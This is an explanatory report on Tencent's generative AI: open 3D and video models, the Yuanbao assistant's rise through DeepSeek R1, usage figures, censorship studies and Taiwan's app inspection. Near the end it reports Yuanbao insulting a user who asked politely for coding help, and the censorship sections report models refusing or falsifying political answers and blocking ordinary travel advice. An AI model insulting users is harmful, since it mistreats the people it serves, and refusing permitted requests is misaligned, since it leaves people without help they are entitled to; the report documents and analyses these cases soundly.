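*Hunyuan3D 2.1* added physically based materials in June 2025. These record how rough or metallic a surface is, among other properties, so that it responds correctly to the lighting in a game. In November 2025 Tencent launched its hosted 3D engine worldwide, with 20 free generations a day per user and an API for companies. By then, Tencent counted over 3 million downloads of its open 3D models on Hugging Face and more than 150 companies in mainland China using the model through its cloud, including Unity China and the 3D-printer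 maker Bambu Lab. The company count is better evidence of practical use, because downloads can include repeats and people who tried the model once.

Tencent has since worked on the faults that matter to professionals. *Hunyuan3D-Buffalo 1.0* (2026) describes a single model that generates and interprets 3D objects and edits them on instruction, trained partly on 12 million examples of edits. Hy3D 3.6, released on 27 November 2026, improves geometric detail and materials, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026). It produces up to 2 million faces, while the latest model from the start-up VAST reaches 5 million, though these counts don't measure how well the faces are placed.

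According to 雷, no 3D company has a decisive lead. One researcher told 雷 that specialised start-ups still beat some of the big companies' models on certain complex objects. General models are also starting to compete. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can model a house by operating Blender, a standard 3D program.

In video, Tencent has fallen further behind. Closed models from other companies took the top 12 places in the May 2026 text-to-video ranking by Arena (2026). Open models from other companies have since come close to the best closed ones. In Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from August 2026, the open MiniMax H3 scored 1184, against 1191 for ByteDance's leading Seedance 2.0. MiniMax H3 also leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which has no Tencent model in the top six. Both Artificial Analysis rankings test video with sound,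 which HunyuanVideo 1.5 was not built to produce.

Researchers still use the original HunyuanVideo. *Token2Tile* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a faster attention method on it and three other models, but the paper's main results come from MiniMax H3 and Wan 2.1.

### Why Tencent gives the models away

Tencent says it opened its video model to revive research that had stagnated because the best models were closed. It also has commercial reasons to develop 3D generation, which can lower the cost of making its own games and which it can sell through its cloud, as 雷 points out. Unlike a start-up such as Meshy, which depends on selling 3D generation, Tencent earns most of its money elsewhere, so it loses little by giving a model away. Free models may also bring developers to its cloud.

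Tencent also gets free research in return for releasing its weights. Zhang and colleagues needed HunyuanVideo's weights to speed it up, and nine months later Tencent was using a version of their method. Tencent also uses other companies' open models, including Stable Diffusion and an Alibaba model that processes prompts in HunyuanVideo 1.5.

Tencent does not release every model for download. 钛媒体's *腾讯混元发布Hy3D 3.6，支持200万面与8K PBR贴图* reports that Tencent offers Hy3D 3.6 through an API and has built it into its own platform for making game assets, but mentions no download.

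### Licences, deepfakes and control

HunyuanVideo's licence bars users in the European Union, among other places, although the paper *HunyuanVideo* presents its training data collection as compliant with EU privacy law. The ban is only a legal restriction and does not technically prevent the model from running there.

The same weakness applies to abuse, and sexual deepfakes are an obvious danger. Tencent extended HunyuanVideo to animate a photograph of a person and trained that version further on two million portrait videos. Other versions make the person speak in time with a recording or copy movements from another video. These functions are useful for film and games, but they also let someone put a real person into a fake scene. The data filters described in Tencent's report cover picture quality, text and logos, and none is designed to exclude nudity or recognisable people.

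A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse prompts, check finished videos and close accounts. If it releases the weights, its best opportunity to prevent misuse is before release, when it can remove explicit material from the training data and test what the model will produce. That protection is limited because others can train the missing ability back in. Zhang and colleagues needed eight hours on eight chips to adapt HunyuanVideo to their new form of attention, and adding a particular face or type of scene may take less.

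After releasing a model, Tencent can take down its own download page, ask other sites to remove abusive versions and sue people who break the licence. But it can't see what users generate on their own computers, and it can't make them delete their copies or install a safer version. HunyuanVideo 1.5 made control harder because it runs on a gaming graphics card, so abusers no longer need to rent data-centre chips from a cloud company that could cut them off.

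## How Tencent runs Yuanbao: DeepSeek, distribution and censorship

Yuanbao runs on Tencent's own servers, which gives Tencent control that it loses when it releases a model's weights. Tencent chooses which models answer, what the app refuses to discuss and how heavily WeChat promotes it. Even so, Yuanbao attracted few users in the first nine months after its launch in May 2024. Lu's *Riding the DeepSeek wave* cites an estimate by DataEye, a marketing-data firm, that Yuanbao had 1.18 million downloads on Apple devices in the third quarter of 2024. DataEye's estimates were 71.68 million for Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and 30.16 million for Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI.

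Downloads overstate how many people keep using an app. Doubao had 56 million monthly users in November 2024 and Kimi had about 22 million, according to the research firm QuestMobile, cited in Peng's *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*. Doubao had fewer monthly users than downloads on Apple devices alone, so either many people tried the app and left, or one of the estimates is off. But Yuanbao was too far behind for any plausible correction to close the gap.

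Tencent had not tried very hard. An insider told Lu's outlet, Jiemian, that the company doubted language models would make money and saw its work on them as mainly defensive. Tencent advertised Yuanbao mostly inside its own products. In January 2025 it moved the app from its engineering group to its cloud group, which soon took over Tencent's web browser and other AI products.

### Offering a competitor's model

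In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to the best American ones at much lower cost. DeepSeek had published the weights, so Tencent could run its own copy, and on 13 February it added the full version to Yuanbao for free. Four days later Tencent began testing its own reasoning model, T1, with selected users, who could send a question to either model, according to Fortune. TechNode reported that Tencent extended T1 to all users on 19 February.

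Pony Ma, Tencent's founder, compared using both in-house and open models to publishing both Tencent's own games and other studios' games, according to Fortune (2025). The comparison explains part of the appeal, since a publisher can profit from another studio's hit. But Tencent charges for games, whereas it offered R1 for free, paid for the computing and gained users in return. Lu interprets this as a way to give Hunyuan time to improve, which is consistent with how soon T1 appeared alongside R1.

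ByteDance and Alibaba were more cautious and kept their own models more separate from DeepSeek. They also had more to lose. ByteDance's Doubao already had tens of millions of users, and sending them to DeepSeek would have weakened the company's own model. Yuanbao had very few users, so Tencent risked little by admitting that a competitor had a better model. The risk came later, because people who had installed Yuanbao to get DeepSeek had no particular reason to stay once DeepSeek's own app worked properly.

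### Why the downloads jumped

Yuanbao passed Doubao on 22 February to take second place among free apps in Apple's Chinese store. By 3 March it was first, ahead of DeepSeek's own app, with Doubao fourth. Four things happened at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to Yuanbao's rise.

DeepSeek became so popular that its servers could not meet demand, and TechNode reported that users who kept seeing a message that the server was busy looked for the same model elsewhere. Yuanbao and Baidu's Ernie Bot both offered it, so the model and the overloaded servers don't explain why people chose Tencent's app.

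Advertising explains more of that choice. Tencent released 55,000 ads for Yuanbao between 18 and 23 February, 345 per cent more than in the previous six days, according to DataEye figures in Lv's *Tencent Boosts Paid Ads for AI Assistant App*. It also bought ad space on Baidu searches for "deepseek", which put Yuanbao in front of people looking for DeepSeek. Doubao and Kimi had run bigger campaigns in the past, but Tencent had the advantage of advertising a famous model when people could not get it from its maker.

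How much Tencent spent on this advertising is uncertain. TechNode relayed an industry estimate of 2.81 billion yuan (about $390 million) over 27 days, but this may be too high. Tencent placed ads on nearly all of its own products, and an estimate at list prices would count space that it didn't have to buy.

Yuanbao's final boost came from WeChat, which has more than a billion users. WeChat had begun testing a search function that used R1, but when traffic overloaded it, WeChat directed users to download Yuanbao instead. No competitor could do the same. DeepSeek probably created the demand, while advertising and WeChat directed it to Yuanbao. Nobody has published figures that would separate these effects, such as the number of installations that came through WeChat's links.

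The ranking covers only new downloads on Apple devices in one country over a short period, so it proves less than the headlines suggested. An app that most people already have can rank below a newcomer, which may partly explain why Doubao came fourth. The chart also doesn't show how many people opened Yuanbao again, or whether they chose Hunyuan or DeepSeek when they did.

### Yuanbao inside WeChat

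Tencent next brought Yuanbao into WeChat, at first under the name Red Envelope Assistant, after the digital gifts of money that WeChat users send each other. In tests, it answered questions about images and files and summarised web links and articles from WeChat's public accounts. Users no longer needed to install another app, and the assistant could use material that its competitors could not easily reach.

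Tencent later made its own model the main one in Yuanbao. Caixin reported the switch in a headline in April 2026, when Tencent released a preview of Hy3. The full version followed in July, along with free agent functions for multi-step tasks, according to 财新网's *腾讯发布混元3大模型正式版 元宝接入并上线免费Agent功能* (2026). Tencent said that conversations in Yuanbao had given it feedback for improving the model and that Hy3 had reduced the app's rate of fabrications, but this time it gave no percentage. The word "main" implies that there are other models, but the report doesn't specify whether users can still choose DeepSeek.

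So the time that Tencent bought in February 2025 was about fourteen months. Whether it kept the users is a separate matter.

### How many people use it

QuestMobile's figures for September 2026 show a large gap between Doubao and the other assistants. The table combines data from 杨 (2026), *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*, and 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Qwen here means Alibaba's assistant app, not its models of the same name.

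| App | Monthly users | Daily users (30 September) | Uses per user per month | Minutes per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 419 million | 181 million | 72.0 | 132.5 |
| Qwen | 158 million | 29 million | under 20 | not given |
| DeepSeek | 123 million | not given | 65.9 | 136.7 |
| Yuanbao | not given | not given | 38.7 | 78.6 |

Mixing monthly and daily user counts can mislead, because someone who opens an app only once in September still counts as a monthly user. Qwen has more than a third of Doubao's monthly users but less than a sixth of its daily users, so most of Qwen's users open it only occasionally.

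Neither report gives a total for Yuanbao, but figures from another data firm, Xsignal, provide a rough ceiling. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) lists DeepSeek fourth in Xsignal's July 2026 ranking, with 139 million monthly users, and Yuanbao was not among the three apps above it. Yuanbao should therefore have had fewer than 139 million. Xsignal's counts are hard to compare with QuestMobile's, since Xsignal gave Doubao 529 million users in July, about a quarter more than QuestMobile did two months later.

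Yuanbao users open the app a little more than once a day on average, about half as often as Doubao users open Doubao. Each visit lasts about two minutes, the same as for DeepSeek and slightly longer than for Doubao. People seem to find Yuanbao useful enough when they open it, but fewer have made it a habit.

On 18 November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company first expected and that Tencent had substantially cut spending on the app. The company now aims to make Yuanbao more capable instead of expanding its user base, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026). Tencent is still investing heavily in AI. 黄 (2026), in *腾讯总裁刘炽平*, reported that its capital spending in the same quarter, mostly on data centres and other computing infrastructure, was 81.4 billion yuan,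 more than six times the figure a year earlier.

Tencent is putting the money into products with a clearer use. WorkBuddy, an assistant for office tasks, had 32 million monthly users in September, and Lau said its latest week of revenue annualized to more than $500 million. Xiaowei, a newer assistant built into WeChat, has reached 30 million daily users while still in a widening test, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯刘炽平：微信“小微”日活达3000万* (2026). Qwen has about as many daily users, but the Xiaowei figure is Tencent's own and may include people who tapped one of the assistant's more than 30 entry points in WeChat out of curiosity.

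Tencent also applied what it had learned about cost to Xiaowei. The assistant has to be free for everyone on WeChat, so Tencent uses a small model, and Lau expects a full launch to cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did earlier in 2026. Lau conceded that Xiaowei is less capable than Meta's assistant, Muse, for now. In February 2025 Tencent used WeChat to send people to a separate app, which then had to get them to return every day. Xiaowei is inside WeChat, which they already use.

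### Where censorship can enter

The Interim Measures apply to whichever assistant Chinese users choose. A company can meet their political requirements at several points, and its choice determines whether a restriction remains in a downloaded model or applies only on the company's servers.

Censorship first affects a model through its training data. Decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese web, so a model trained on it may contain little information about them even if its developer removes nothing more. Developers can then train the model to refuse certain questions by rewarding it for turning them down. Both effects end up in the weights. Filters are separate programs that check a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. They are part of the hosted service, so somebody who downloads the weights doesn't get them.

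伊藤 and 高口 collected two published descriptions of such filters, neither from Tencent. In 2023, Baidu described how it cleans training data, sorts incoming questions, checks answers and rewrites leading questions to make them harmless. One of its examples was a question about which countries have diplomatic relations with Taiwan. The security company 360 checked both questions and answers for sensitive words and ended the conversation if it found any. It updated its word list every ten minutes, and human reviewers and the authorities checked samples of the flagged conversations.

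Tencent may well do something similar, since officials expect a content filter when a company files a model. It also had to repair a chatbot called Baby Q in 2017, after too little control let the bot make remarks that a headline called "reactionary". But the details of 360's system, such as the ten-minute updates, may not apply to Tencent.

伊藤 and 高口 also tested how much of the censorship is in the weights. They downloaded eight Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models and asked each one 50 sensitive questions three times. They chose downloads partly because Chinese online services require real-name registration, which makes it risky to ask such questions repeatedly. The Chinese models avoided 15.2 per cent of the questions on average and the Llama models 0.16 per cent. No server-side filter was involved, so the Chinese developers had trained the avoidance into the models.

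An answer can be wrong without being censored. For example, when asked about Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for democratic reform, Llama described it as a constitution that the Communist Party had issued in 1921.

Yuanbao lets users choose between Hunyuan and DeepSeek's R1. If R1 refuses a question in the app, the refusal may come from DeepSeek's training or from Tencent's filter. A tester could tell which by asking both models the same question in the app and then asking downloaded copies of both. Tencent's filter is the likely cause if both models refuse in the app but the downloaded copies answer. If R1 refuses both in the app and as a downloaded copy, while Hunyuan answers in both cases, the cause is DeepSeek's training.

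### Taiwan's inspection

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, published the results of an inspection of Yuanbao and four other Chinese AI apps on 16 November 2025. Yuanbao failed 10 of 15 security indicators, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025). Alibaba's Tongyi failed 11, Doubao 10, Baidu's Yiyan 9 and DeepSeek 8. All five asked for the user's location, collected screenshots and made users accept privacy terms that the bureau considered unreasonable.

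These results concern the phone app and don't depend on which model answers. They are more reliable than the other half of the inspection because the inspectors used a published standard from Taiwan's digital ministry, as Taipei Times reported. The inspectors tested only Chinese apps, so the scores don't show whether ChatGPT or an ordinary shopping app would have done better.

The bureau also said that the apps' answers called Taiwan "a province of China", claimed that the central government in Beijing currently governs it, and avoided terms such as "human rights" and "Tiananmen Square Massacre". It reported these findings for the five apps together, so they don't show how often Yuanbao gave such answers or whether Hunyuan or DeepSeek generated them.

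The bureau has a stake in the result, since it exists to protect Taiwan from Beijing and used the inspection to urge people not to download Chinese apps. Its account of the apps' answers about Taiwan is still believable, because an app that called Taiwan a country would risk breaking the Interim Measures' ban on encouraging separatism. Its claim that the apps avoid words like "democracy" and "freedom" is harder to accept without seeing the questions and answers, because official Chinese texts often use both words.

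### What a better test looks like

Pan and Xu use a stronger design in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events that censors had removed from social media. They put each question to nine models, in most cases 100 times, in separate conversations and in random order. This gives up to 14,500 answers per model in each language, enough to distinguish consistent behavior from chance.

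In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 3 per cent. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu then tested explanations other than regulation. Chinese training text did not seem to be the whole cause, because refusals became less frequent in English but the gap between Chinese and other models remained much larger than the gap between languages. Nor did the Chinese models seem to be simply weaker or more prone to refuse any question, because the difference mostly vanished on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the Interim Measures, refused least, though its university origins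 may also explain that. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves that regulation caused the refusals.

Tencent made none of the nine models, nor any of the twelve that 伊藤 and 高口 tested. DeepSeek's 36 per cent can't be applied to Yuanbao either, because Pan and Xu reached the models through APIs and a consumer app may add its own filters. In their manual tests, for example, Ernie Bot sometimes deleted a whole conversation.

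The questions are public, so anyone could put them to Tencent's models. Testing the open weights of Hy3 and Hy4 would show what Tencent has trained into them, and asking the same questions in Yuanbao would show what the app adds. Ordinary questions would be worth including too, because most users are more often bothered by a filter that blocks too much than by one that blocks Charter 08. DeepSeek, for example, refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

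### The abusive reply

Yuanbao's best-known bad answer came in response to a coding request, not a political question. Around the start of January 2026, a user who had asked for help with a website's code got a string of insults ending in "Get lost now!" *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) reports that the user posted screenshots of the whole conversation, which showed polite requests and no sensitive subjects.

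Tencent apologised in the comments under the post. It said that it had checked the logs, that the user had done nothing to provoke the reply and that, despite some people's suspicions, no employee had written it. It called the incident a rare malfunction of the model and promised an internal review. An analyst guessed that the model had picked up the language from irritable notes that programmers leave in their code. That guess is plausible, since the insults came during a programming task.

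The phrase "rare malfunction" doesn't explain the cause, and Tencent's apology didn't name the model. Tencent ran the service regardless of which model wrote the insults, and any check it had on finished answers failed to stop the reply. Days earlier, the CAC had published draft rules that would require providers of conversational AI to ensure that their models don't insult people.
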